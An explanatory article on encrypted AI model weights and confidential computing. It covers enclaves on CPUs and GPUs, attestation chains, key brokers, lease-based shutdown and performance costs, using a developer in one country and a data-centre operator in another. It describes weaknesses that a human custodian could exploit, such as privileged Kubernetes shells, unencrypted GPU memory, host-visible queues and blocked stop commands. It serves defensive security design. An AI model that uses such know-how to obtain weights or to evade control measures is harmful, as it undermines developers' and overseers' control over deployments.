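# Encrypted model weights and confidential computing: holding the servers without controlling the AI

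## What it means to hold a model without being able to use it

Encrypted model weights and confidential computing are techniques for running an AI model on computers that belong to someone other than the model's owner. One party, the custodian, stores the model's files on its servers. Another party, the key holder, has the cryptographic keys and decides whether anyone may decrypt the files, which are useless without the keys. This separation would let companies sell the use of a model in places where they own no machines. Governments also have an interest in it, because the country that hosts a model may not be the country that controls it.

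### Weights and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, which passes data through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, given by a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, until its output improves (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a security study for the research organisation RAND, uses the word a little more broadly, to mean every parameter that a model learns in training. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

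On a disk, weights are ordinary files. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives the size of one older model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, as 70 billion weights at two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can gather its weights on a few guarded servers, whereas its research know-how is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights are therefore practical to lock up, but a thief who gets them has the whole product and can use it for his own purposes. Nevo and colleagues count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

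Inference is the process of producing answers with a trained model. Software first cuts the user's request into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. The vocabulary of the Qwen3.5 models has 248,320 entries, according to *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026). The software takes the highest-scoring token, or draws one at random in proportion to the scores, adds it to the text and starts again. A 500-token answer takes about 500 rounds.

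In each round the chip has to read the weights from its memory. (Strictly, it reads the weights that the calculation touches, as *RUBATO* (2026) puts it, and some designs use only part of the model for any one token.) When few requests arrive at once, this reading sets the pace. Erdil's formula for the time per token is then

time per token = p × N / B

where p is the number of bytes per weight, N the number of weights and B the number of bytes that the memory can deliver per second. Suppose a chip holds the 140-gigabyte model and its memory delivers 3 terabytes a second. Each token takes about 47 thousandths of a second, or some 21 tokens a second for a single user. Serving many users together raises the total, because one reading of the weights can serve a whole batch of requests.

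### Why the weights must be readable

The developer can encrypt the weight files on disk and in transit over a network, but neither protects the weights once the model starts running, because the chip has to multiply the user's input by their actual values. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, writes in its guide *Confidential Computing for AI* that data and models "must eventually be decrypted in system memory". Mathematical methods exist for computing on numbers that stay encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that these were not yet mature enough for inference at the scale and speed required.

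Operators load a model's weights into the memory of the AI chip (the GPU) once and leave them there. Decrypting each piece only when the chip needs it, and fetching it again for every token, would be too slow over the links that servers have now. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the encrypted connection between the main processor and the GPU on a recent server at about 10 gigabytes a second. At that rate, fetching the 140-gigabyte model would take 14 seconds for each token. The weights also stay unencrypted in the GPU's memory because, according to *CloakLM* (2026), the chip needs fast access to them on every pass and decrypting them each time would add too much overhead.

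A model's weights stay readable in memory for as long as the model is serving customers. On an unprotected server, Asad and Grunseid note, they can be read by the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers), possibly another customer, and anyone with physical access. The custodian controls most of these people and programs. Confidential computing is an attempt to shut them out by decrypting the weights only inside a hardware-protected area called an enclave.

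### The developer in A and the data centre in B

Suppose a developer in country A has trained a model, and an operator in country B owns a data centre. The operator's staff install the servers, hold the door keys and pay the electricity bill. Ministries, hospitals and firms in B want to use the model on servers close by, perhaps because B's law requires their data to stay in the country, or because a nearby server responds faster. The developer wants their business but does not want the operator, or the government of B, to get a copy of the model.

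Real companies have begun to negotiate such arrangements. OpenAI, in *OpenAI for Countries* (2025), set out its terms for placing models with partner states: nobody gets access to the models without its direct approval, and each deployment of a new model goes through a risk evaluation beforehand. The statement promises hardware-backed security and strong cryptographic safeguards without describing either. It is a declaration of what the developer intends to control. Whether it can do so in a building that it does not own is a technical matter, and "control" is too loose a word for settling it. It covers at least six separate powers:

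- To run the model is to get it to do work. This takes readable weights and suitable hardware together, and having it amounts to usable access, as opposed to possession of the encrypted files.
- To stop it is to end its work at a given place. Stopping one copy does nothing to a second copy elsewhere.
- To copy it is to obtain the weights in a form that will run on other machines. Duplicating an encrypted file does not count.
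- To change it is to alter the weights by further training, or to alter the software around them, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests.
- To observe its use is to see what users ask and what the model answers, or at least who uses it and how much.
- To direct it is to decide which tasks it does, and for whom.

When a developer serves a model from its own machines, it has nearly all of these. In an October 2023 post quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it kept the weights of its most capable models to itself and its partner Microsoft, and gave everyone else access through an API, an interface to which customers' software sends requests. Customers share the power to direct because they write the requests, but the developer decides which requests to accept. It can also cut customers off, so a decision made in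 A can end access for users in B overnight.

Someone who holds readable weights, by contrast, can use the model without the developer's cooperation. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. A government can run them on networks with no outside connection, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that it then needs no relationship with OpenAI and has no usage policy to negotiate. The recipient can also retrain the model and remove its safeguards. The developer keeps its own copy but cannot control or recall the recipient's.

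With encrypted weights on the servers in B, the developer hopes for something in between:

| Power | Served from the developer's machines | Readable weights handed over | Encrypted weights in B (the aim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Developer | Recipient | Developer and operator, only together |
| Stop | Developer | Recipient | Either one |
| Copy | Developer | Recipient | Developer |
| Change | Developer | Recipient | Developer |
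| Observe | Developer | Recipient | Depends on the software |
| Direct | Users, within the developer's limits | Recipient | Depends on the software |

The operator in B can always stop the model by switching off the power. The developer can stop it only if the machines in B need something from A to keep running. The ability to copy the model need not belong to anyone. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that an owner may want to keep the weights out of its own direct reach from the start of training.

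If the developer sends its model to B protected only on disk, the last column becomes the same as the one before it. A contract may forbid the operator from copying the weights, but the operator can still read them from memory at any time, and the developer may never find out.

### Four cryptographic tools

Encryption uses a key to turn readable data into a string that looks random. Anyone with the key can reverse the process, but nobody else has a practical way to do so, even if they know the full method. AES, the method that Asad and Grunseid found in use between the processor and the GPU, is a public standard. Once somebody has decrypted the weights and saved the result, that copy is an unencrypted file, and no later decision about the key affects it.

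A key is a short number. The strongest type of AES key has 256 bits, so control over 140 gigabytes of encrypted weights depends on control over just 32 bytes. A developer in A can send the key to B instantly, withhold it or divide it among several parties. Its small size also makes it easy to steal. AES uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Other methods use a pair of keys. Anyone may know the public key and encrypt with it, but only the private key can decrypt. Engineers usually combine the two methods by encrypting the weights with an AES key and then encrypting that key with the public key of the machine that will receive it.

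A hash is a short number that a fixed calculation produces from a file of any length. The slightest change to the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one, so a computer can check a large program by comparing two hashes. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a server that hashes each stage of its start-up, so that another computer can tell whether the expected software is running before it hands over a key. The hash only identifies the software, so it will still match if the approved program has a flaw that leaks the weights.

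Digital signatures use a key pair in the opposite direction from encryption. The owner of the private key signs a file, and anyone with the public key can check that the owner signed exactly that file. In Anthropic's design, the component with access to the decrypted weights accepts only programs signed by an internal server, which signs code after several engineers have reviewed it. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* applies encryption and signatures to the model itself. The developer encrypts and signs the weights before publishing them, and releases the decryption key after checking the machine that requests it. The private key used for signing must stay secret, because anyone who steals it can sign files in its owner's name.

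### Protecting the model and protecting the user

Much of what companies publish about confidential computing is about protecting users' data rather than the model. A hospital in B, for example, may worry that the operator will read its patients' records as they pass through the server. A system may protect user data, the model, or both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting user data and protecting the model as independent aims that need separate designs, although the hardware is the same.

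The best-known consumer services are designed to protect user data. Google Cloud hosts Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles iPhone users' AI requests, with protections meant to keep those requests private on another company's machines. Such a system may not need to protect the weights; an operator could run a freely downloadable model in an enclave and still give users everything they were promised. A claim that a service is "confidential", or an assurance about patients' records, therefore leaves open whether the custodian could take the model, which is the main question for the developer in A.

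The two aims can also conflict. *Security Model*, by the AI company Cohere, describes a service that aims to prevent every party along the way, including the model's supplier and Cohere itself, from reading prompts or answers. If such a service used encrypted weights in B, the operator could not read the model and the developer could not read the conversations. The developer would still be able to copy the model but would give up much of its ability to observe how the model is used. If a ministry in B then used the model in a way the developer had forbidden, the developer would have to rely on limits already built into the software or on someone else reporting it.

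## How enclaves let a server run a model its owner cannot read

Intel and AMD, which make the main processors in most servers, sell chips with the enclaves that the developer in A needs, and so does NVIDIA. The companies design these chips on the assumption that the server's administrator may be an attacker, so the keys stay inside the chips, where the operating system and the hypervisor cannot reach them.

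NVIDIA has published overviews of its part of the system but few technical details. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the rest from patents, the open parts of NVIDIA's driver software, and traffic they intercepted on a server with H100 GPUs.

### From the disk into the processor

The weights reach B as encrypted files, which the operator can keep on ordinary disks. Its administrator can see the files' sizes and can copy or delete them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that even encrypted weights are worth stealing, because a thief can store them until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

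To use the model, the operator starts a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a complete computer, with its own operating system, and one server can run many of them. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP stop the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's memory. The processor has a separate temporary key for each confidential virtual machine. According to Gu and colleagues, a circuit in the memory controller encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the machine reads it back. An administrator who copies the server's memory gets random-looking bytes, and the hardware is designed to detect any change he makes to that memory. He can still see that the virtual machine is running, and he can shut it down because none of these technologies guarantees that the service stays available.

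Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which one of the operator's programs starts the enclave and relays its messages, since the enclave has no other connection to the outside. The enclave itself should run a general-purpose loader, which fetches the encrypted weights, obtains the key, decrypts the weights and runs the model. The loader is not secret, and it must not contain secrets, because the operator could find them by taking the program apart. Until the key arrives, the operator's server holds the weights only in encrypted form. A key broker checks the machine before releasing the key.

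Any software with enough privileges inside the virtual machine can read the decrypted weights. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get those privileges without attacking the hardware. Many data centres start and manage their workloads with a program called Kubernetes. A Kubernetes administrator with full rights can open a command line with unlimited privileges inside a confidential virtual machine. In B, that administrator would probably work for the operator. Schambach and colleagues propose releasing keys only to the specific application, after checking it separately, and disabling the functions that copy the contents of memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the operator's control programs out of the virtual machine.

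### Two designs for including the GPU

A CPU's enclave protects the CPU and its memory, but large models run on GPUs, which are separate devices. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs for extending the protection to GPUs or any other AI accelerator.

In the first design, the accelerator has its own enclave. It receives the encrypted weights, decrypts them internally, switches off the debugging functions that could expose its memory, and produces its own attestation. If the developer's key goes straight to the accelerator, the main processor needs no enclave, because it only passes on data that it cannot decrypt. Alternatively, an enclave on the main processor can decrypt the weights, re-encrypt them with a key it shares with the accelerator, and send them to the accelerator.

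The second design is for accelerators that lack these features. Either hardware controls allow only the processor's enclave to communicate with the accelerator, or the operator assigns the accelerator to a virtual machine that is one large enclave. The weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that the approach is "not airtight". It could still stop an operator who attacks only through software. But the operator in B can open the case and attach a probe to the connection, so the developer in A needs the first design.

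NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, was the first line of commercial GPUs with an enclave. Gu and colleagues note that the GPU's confidential mode works only with a second enclave, a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, and that anyone who breaks into that virtual machine has effectively defeated the GPU's protection too. The developer in A therefore depends on chips from two manufacturers.

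### Across the link and back

When the GPU starts in confidential mode, NVIDIA's driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU's control processor, which sets up and manages the device, agree on a shared secret. They derive all their other keys from it. Gu and colleagues listed 44 keys for an H100, with different keys for each channel and direction.

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so data passes through a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the virtual machine, the GPU and the administrator can all access. The virtual machine encrypts a block of data and places it there. A copying unit on the GPU fetches the block, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into the GPU's protected memory. The encryption includes a counter, so an attacker who resends an old block only causes an error. The administrator can see the encrypted blocks and measure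 their volume and timing.

The GPU then encrypts the model's answer, and the virtual machine decrypts it and sends it to the user. Whether the administrator can read the text depends on how the developer set up the service. In one arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the user's encrypted connection ends at the operator's software, which can then read every prompt and answer. In the other, the connection ends inside the enclave.

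### What protects the weights in GPU memory

Data-centre GPUs keep the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the GPU. In confidential mode, most of this memory becomes a protected region, and a firewall on the GPU blocks the host from accessing it. Once one of the GPU's computing units has accessed the protected region, the hardware bars that unit from all other memory, so a program cannot copy the weights into unprotected memory. When the GPU resets, it deletes its keys and wipes its memory before anyone outside can read it.

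Gu and colleagues tested the part of the firewall that hides the GPU's control registers, which a host normally uses to manage the device. They read the whole 16-megabyte address range four bytes at a time. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of some 4.2 million reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values. NVIDIA has not published what most registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exposed values matter.

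All of these measures control access. Published accounts differ on whether the chip also encrypts the contents of HBM. Asad and Grunseid write that confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted in GPU memory. *CloakLM* says that Hopper and its successor, Blackwell, only restrict who may read the memory and leave the weights there unencrypted.

The evidence supports *CloakLM*. Its developers have an interest in the matter because they propose a remedy for this gap, but Gu and colleagues, who have no such product, also state that code and data must be in plain form in the GPU's memory during use. They add that NVIDIA's security claims exclude an attacker who opens the package and probes the HBM. The dense layers of a modern GPU package make this difficult, and the attempt would probably destroy the chip. Asad and Grunseid's own list of what the hardware encrypts includes the command channel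 and the connections between chips, but not the memory.

NVIDIA's release notes fit this reading. For a Blackwell confidential mode that assigns one GPU to each virtual machine, NVIDIA states that the chip encrypts its traffic with external video memory. This memory sits in separate chips, where an attacker could tap the wiring. Intel and AMD encrypt a server's main memory, which is also outside the processor package. NVIDIA thus appears to encrypt memory outside the package and to rely on the firewall and the packaging to protect HBM inside it, but this is an inference from the documents, and the company has not stated it as a rule.

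It is unclear whether Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, encrypts its HBM. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises confidentiality and integrity for models on Rubin GPUs, with protection that extends from a single server to a whole rack, but these promises are compatible with either encrypted or unencrypted HBM. A developer would have to find out which one Rubin uses before relying on them.

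An administrator with only software access cannot read the unencrypted HBM, because the firewall blocks him. An operator with laboratory equipment or a flaw in the GPU's firmware to exploit could. *CloakLM* proposes scattering the weights across physical memory, so that a raw copy of the HBM yields only disordered fragments. It describes the aim as making the attack harder, not as keeping the weights secret. The method also fails against anyone who controls the hypervisor, as the operator in B does, so it could only supplement an enclave.

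### Models that need several GPUs

Each H100 in the server Gu and colleagues used has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 140-gigabyte model needs at least two. The GPUs in a server exchange data over a fast connection called NVLink. NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode for Hopper GPUs lets one confidential workload use all eight GPUs in a server. Gu and colleagues report that in this mode the hardware encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. During inference, NVLink mostly carries intermediate results rather than weights, but an operator who tapped it could still observe or alter the model's calculations.

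NVIDIA says its Blackwell servers, the B200 and B300, close this gap by encrypting NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. A single B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for the 140-gigabyte model, but the largest models still have to be spread over several GPUs. Some deployments also divide the work between servers. Asad and Grunseid explain that on current systems, GPUs in different servers cannot exchange data directly in confidential mode, so the data has to pass through the processors and their encrypted staging buffers.

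### What the host can still observe or disturb

Gu and colleagues found six routes by which data passes between the virtual machine and an H100, and for each one they asked what someone in control of the host could read or change.

| Route | What it carries | What the host can read or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Management commands and replies | Contents encrypted; headers and queue positions readable, and changing them could reorder, repeat or drop commands |
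| Transfers through the control processor | Small blocks of data | Contents encrypted; timing shows whether a block is large or small |
| Fault reports | Records of memory errors | Contents encrypted; a pointer reveals when a new fault occurs |
| Unified memory | Commands for moving data between processor and GPU | Set-up queue readable and changeable, but signatures should stop forged commands |
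| Memory wiping | Commands to erase freed memory | Commands readable but signed; the signal that a wipe has finished is unprotected |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform | Weights, user data and the programs that process them | Unknown, because the software is closed |

None of these weaknesses gives the operator the weights. The leaks show how busy the GPU is and what kind of operation it is performing. Interference is more serious because an operator could disrupt the order of commands or fake the signal that a wipe has finished. Gu and colleagues describe this as a partial loss of integrity. They reported the weaknesses to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the headers and queues too.

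The unknown in the last row matters to the developer in A because the weights take that route. Gu and colleagues could see which keys the CUDA software requested, and they inferred from these how it probably encrypts its transfers. A test by Asad and Grunseid partly confirms their inference. They copied 8.25 gibibytes from a GPU to the processor while monitoring the decryption software, and counted 17,505 calls that together handled 8.44 gibibytes. Bulk data therefore seems to travel in encrypted form, although a count of decryption calls cannot rule out a leak elsewhere in the software.

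### How the developer checks a machine it cannot see

All of this protection depends on settings that the operator's staff control. They could start the server with confidential mode switched off, or substitute a program that imitates an enclave and saves the weights to disk. The developer therefore withholds the key until the machine has proved what it is by attestation. For an NVIDIA GPU, according to the accounts by Gu and colleagues, Schambach and colleagues and NVIDIA, the procedure has five steps:

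1. During manufacturing, NVIDIA fuses a private key into each GPU. The company states that no software or firmware ever has access to it. A certificate from NVIDIA links the matching public key to that particular GPU.
2. When the GPU starts, it runs firmware only if the firmware carries a valid signature. It then combines its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to derive a second key pair for signing reports. The key from the factory signs a certificate for this second pair.
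3. A checking program, the verifier, sends the GPU a random number. The GPU returns a signed report that contains this number and 64 measurement records. The random number prevents the operator from presenting an old report again.
4. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates that leads from the report up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because a manipulated driver could supply a false one. It also asks an online NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
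5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's list of correct measurements for the firmware and driver versions in use and compares them with the report. If any value differs, the GPU fails.

The processor produces a similar report. On a TDX system, the hardware measures the virtual machine's software as it starts, and a separate enclave on the same server signs the result with a key that Intel has certified. The developer needs both reports because the GPU's covers only the GPU. The processor's report covers the software that will handle the weights, and also the verifier if it runs inside the virtual machine. NVIDIA runs a remote attestation service that checks the two reports together.

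If both reports pass, the developer knows that genuine chips from the named manufacturers are running in B and that particular software was loaded on them. The developer cannot tell from the reports where the machines are or whether anyone has opened the case. The check also normally runs once, at start-up, so it does not slow down users' requests, but the developer learns nothing from it about what happens to the machine afterwards.

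Attestation replaces trust in the operator with trust in the manufacturers. NVIDIA installs the keys, signs the certificates, publishes the correct measurements and runs the service that announces revocations. Intel and AMD vouch for their processors. Anyone who obtained a manufacturer's signing keys could make a fake machine pass attestation, and the manufacturers' home governments might gain influence through them. Attestation offers less protection if the custodian designs its own hardware. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a system called Nitro, in which AWS's own hypervisor supplies the attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an outside firm has reviewed AWS's claims about Nitro, but a developer using it to protect a model from AWS would still be relying on AWS's own assurances.

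### Agreeing on the software

A measurement is useful only if the developer knows which program it belongs to and what that program does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to inspect the source code of the enclave's program. This is not enough, because computers run a compiled version, and whoever compiles it could add something. If the operator in B compiled the program, it might insert a function that copies out the weights. If the developer compiled it, a hospital in B could not be sure that its patients' records were not being sent to A.

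The best solution they describe is a reproducible build, which produces exactly the same file no matter who runs it. One party publishes the compiled program, and the others compile the source code themselves and compare the results. If the files match, everyone knows which measurement to expect from the enclave. If a reproducible build is not possible, specialists can compare the compiled program with its source code, or the parties can use a third party's program that outsiders have already examined.

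The program should also be small. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the components the enclave needs, because a flaw in any of them could expose the weights. A flaw in the tools that compile the program could expose them too. They cite a 2016 demonstration in which an enclave's build tools came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced the tools.

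### What it costs in speed

The slowdown from confidential mode depends far more on the serving software than on the encryption. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models with the mode on and off, on one server with eight B200 GPUs and an Intel processor, and changed nothing else. Both work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company. They tested only speed and assumed that the protection works. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, tested a B300 server in 2026. Schambach and colleagues used an older H200.

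| Measured by | Set-up | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, adapted software, 72 billion weights | Under 1% in most tests |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, adapted software, 229 billion weights | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, same software and model | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, stock software, 8 billion weights | 34 to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training at 16-bit precision | 10 to 13% |
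| NVIDIA | B300 server, adapted software, 397 billion weights | 1.0 to 7.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, 8 billion weights | 35 to 63% |

The large losses come mainly from the many small messages between the processor and the GPU. To produce one token, the processor sends the GPU a long series of commands, and Asad and Grunseid found that each takes about 12 millionths of a second longer in confidential mode. The delay is then

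extra time per step = number of commands × 12 microseconds

where a step produces one token for every user in the batch. With vLLM, a widely used serving program, a model with 9 billion weights needed about 185 commands per step. That added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5, and throughput fell by a third. The delay per step is fixed, so it matters less when each step takes longer, as it does with a larger model or more simultaneous users. This probably explains part of the heavy loss that Schambach and colleagues measured. Their model was small, and the loss shrank from 63% to 35% as they raised the batch from one request to 64.

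Engineers can avoid most of these commands by recording the series once and letting the GPU replay it as a unit. In a synthetic test by Asad and Grunseid, this reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04. The 34 to 39% loss has a related cause. Stock software normally copies each finished token back to the processor while the GPU works on the next one, but confidential mode makes the GPU wait for the copy unless the software uses a background process to do the copying.

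Software cannot remove the slowdown caused by encrypting NVLink. Asad and Grunseid measured a 10 to 18% loss of bandwidth between GPUs, and small transfers took about four times as long. Training slows most because the GPUs exchange data constantly. In one test with 8-bit numbers, which shorten the calculation but not the exchange, training steps took 24% longer. In inference, the GPUs exchange the most data while reading the user's prompt, so the slowdown shrinks as answers get longer. On eight GPUs, it was 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048.

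Loading the weights is also slower, but this happens only at start-up. The encrypted link carries at most about 10 gigabytes a second, and carried only 3.5 in one test, compared with about 52 without encryption. The 140-gigabyte model could take 40 seconds to load instead of three. Newer standards would let the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory without a staging buffer. Linux gained its first support for them in February 2026, but Asad and Grunseid did not have a system that could use them. They also did not measure attestation, start-up time or models spread over several servers, so their figures do not cover the largest deployments.

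For the developer in A, a 3% loss means the operator needs about 3% more GPUs to serve the same users. Confidential mode also disables the GPU's detailed timing and profiling functions, because an attacker could use them to learn about the protected data. Engineers trying to find out why a model in B is slow have to rely on measurements from the processor and the overall speed.

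## How the key holder decides whether the model starts and keeps running

Attestation lets the developer in A check what is running on the machine in B. A key broker is a service that holds the model's decryption key, or can fetch it, and uses attestation to release the key only to machines that satisfy the developer's policy. The broker therefore controls whether the model starts, but whether it keeps running depends on the software that has received the key and on the network between the two countries.

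### One key release, step by step

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads inside enclaves, published an open specification for this exchange called the Weight Custody Manifest. A developer signs off the conditions under which a customer's machine may decrypt the weights, and the weights stay encrypted until the machine proves that it meets them. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the exchange, which has four steps:

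1. The program that will run the model asks the broker for a challenge, a number that works only once.
2. The processor, and the GPU if the policy requires it, produce attestation reports. The reports tie together the challenge, the measurement of the running program and a transport key that belongs to this one launch of the program.
3. The broker checks the signatures, the certificate chains, whether anyone has revoked a certificate, and whether the evidence is fresh.
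4. If everything matches, the broker seals the model key, which means encrypting it so that only this launch of the program can open it. If anything does not match, the broker sends no key.

As in any attestation, the challenge guards against old reports and the measurement guards against substituted software. The transport key prevents the operator in B from starting an approved enclave, letting it pass the checks, and then diverting the broker's reply to his own program. The broker encrypts the model's decryption key with the transport key, so that program would receive only a string it could not decrypt.

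NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a similar procedure, in which the verifier rejects stale evidence, unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features, revoked certificates and GPUs in an unapproved state. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a version for Kubernetes, in which the broker passes the evidence to a separate attestation service. This service can use NVIDIA's or Intel's own service to verify the hardware, so a refusal can come from a chip manufacturer as well as from the developer.

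Routine maintenance can also lead the key holder to refuse the key. In an emergency the operator may relaunch or replace the virtual machine, but NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* warns that if the repair changes a measured component, the old policy will no longer release the key. Someone must first review, approve and register the new measurement. If the operator in B installs new firmware overnight, the model may be unable to restart until the developer's staff in A approve the change.

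OPAQUE's specification is a developer preview. Its reference software passes all 91 public conformance tests, which come in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. However, the tests only check the protocol's logic against invented certificates, and they skip the cryptographic verification of GPU reports. In the public demonstration, the broker and the workload run in one ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key.

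OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers at Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. It also says that two independent builds of its software kit gave identical output across 5,948 files, as reproducible builds should. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, so the developer in A would have to repeat the hardware test on the machines in B. Help Net Security points out that even then, the developer could not tell whether a valid signature came from a genuine chip or from an attacker who had extracted the chip's signing key.

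### Who holds what in NVIDIA's design

NVIDIA's procedure belongs to a reference architecture, a published blueprint for running proprietary models on customers' premises. In NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the blueprint, the company promises that the model's provider keeps exclusive control of the weights while the customer keeps its data to itself. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among seven parties, four of which matter most here:

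| Party | In the running example | Controls | Must not have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Developer in A | Weights, contents of the virtual machine, key-release policy | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs |
| Data owner | Hospital or ministry in B | Which data enters, who may use the service, how long records stay | Readable weights or model keys |
| Platform operator | Data-centre operator in B | Servers, firmware updates, network, storage | Readable weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
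| Key-release authority | Open to negotiation | Approved measurements, key-release rules, key manager | Administration of the servers, by default |

The blueprint does not protect against a malicious virtual machine supplied by the developer, flaws in the software that runs the model, an application that logs users' prompts, side channels (indirect clues such as timing), physical attacks, or a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service. It also relies on the operator to keep the service available, because the operator can still "power the box off, block the network, or refuse to launch" the virtual machine.

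Who controls the release of the keys matters most to the developer. Under NVIDIA's procedure, the developer loads the keys and the release policy into a key manager on the customer's premises. The example in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* uses key-management software from the security company Fortanix, which is available as an online service or installed on site. The model provider controls the policy for the model's key, and the customer controls the infrastructure and its availability. This division works only if the operator's employees cannot change the policy. An employee with full rights over the key manager could approve the measurement of a program that copies the weights, and the broker would then release the key to that program. The developer can keep those rights, put the broker in A, or split the key so that no single party can release it.

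A broker in A gives the developer more control, but the model cannot restart without a connection to A. A key manager in B can restart the model during a network failure, but it can also keep restarting it after the developer has changed its mind, if the new instructions cannot get through.

### Withdrawing a key from a running model

To revoke the operator's access, the developer tells the broker to refuse the next request. This is simple and works well for machines that are switched off. In NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the test for a disabled model key requires decryption to fail when the virtual machine boots or the service starts. If the key manager fails, a machine that is starting up also gets no key, so the model does not run.

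A running model no longer needs the broker, because the readable weights are already in the GPU's memory. Even deleting the key from the enclave would not stop it. The model could go on answering requests for months, until a power failure or a software update forced a restart. NVIDIA's list of acceptance tests does not include a test for stopping a model that is already running.

The developer could build a stop command into the software, so that a signed message from A makes the program erase the weights and shut down. The operator cannot forge or alter the message, but he controls the network it has to cross and can block it.

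A lease avoids this weakness because the model stops unless its permission is renewed. The broker grants permission for a fixed period, and the software in the enclave has to renew it before the period ends. If the software cannot do so, it stops accepting requests, erases the weights from the GPU's memory and deletes the key. The operator cannot remove this function without changing the software's measurement, and the broker would then refuse to release the key at the next start. But the developer has to write the function correctly, because attestation does not detect a faulty timer.

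Fortanix's software already produces regular attestation signals, or heartbeats, which operators monitor in NVIDIA's example. A developer could require a fresh attestation for each lease renewal, so that the check would also detect changes to the machine since it started. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft for public review by an American research organisation, covers problems such as how often to repeat the check, how to reject old evidence, and how to handle a reboot. To stop the model, the software in the enclave still has to respond when a check fails or does not take place.

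### A 24-hour lease when the network fails

Suppose the broker is in A, the lease lasts 24 hours, and the software in B renews it at half past every hour. At noon on Monday, somebody cuts the connection between the two countries.

| Time | Developer in A | Operator and users in B |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 11:30, last renewal | Can refuse the next renewal or send a stop command | Have full service until at least 11:30 on Tuesday |
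| Monday 12:00, connection fails | Loses the ability to send commands or updates, and any usage reports it was receiving | Notice no change, if users connect from inside B |
| Monday afternoon and night | Can only wait for the lease to run out | Keep the service, but lose it at once if the machine restarts |
| Tuesday 11:30, lease expires | Knows that the model should have stopped, but cannot check | Lose the model |
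| Connection returns | Decides whether to grant a new lease | Regain the service after a new attestation and reloading of the weights, if the developer agrees |

The users in B get 23 and a half hours of service after the cut. If the connection had failed just after a renewal they would have had 24 hours, and just before one they would have had 23. In general,

L − r ≤ remaining service ≤ L

where L is the length of the lease and r is the time between renewals. The formula assumes that renewals have been succeeding and that the machine does not restart.

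The same formula gives the delay when the developer decides to cut the operator off. If the operator blocks the stop command, the model runs for another 23 to 24 hours. The software in the enclave cannot distinguish a broken cable from one the operator has unplugged to avoid a shutdown, so it has to treat both the same way. A longer lease therefore protects a hospital against longer network failures, but it also gives an operator the same extra time to defy the developer.

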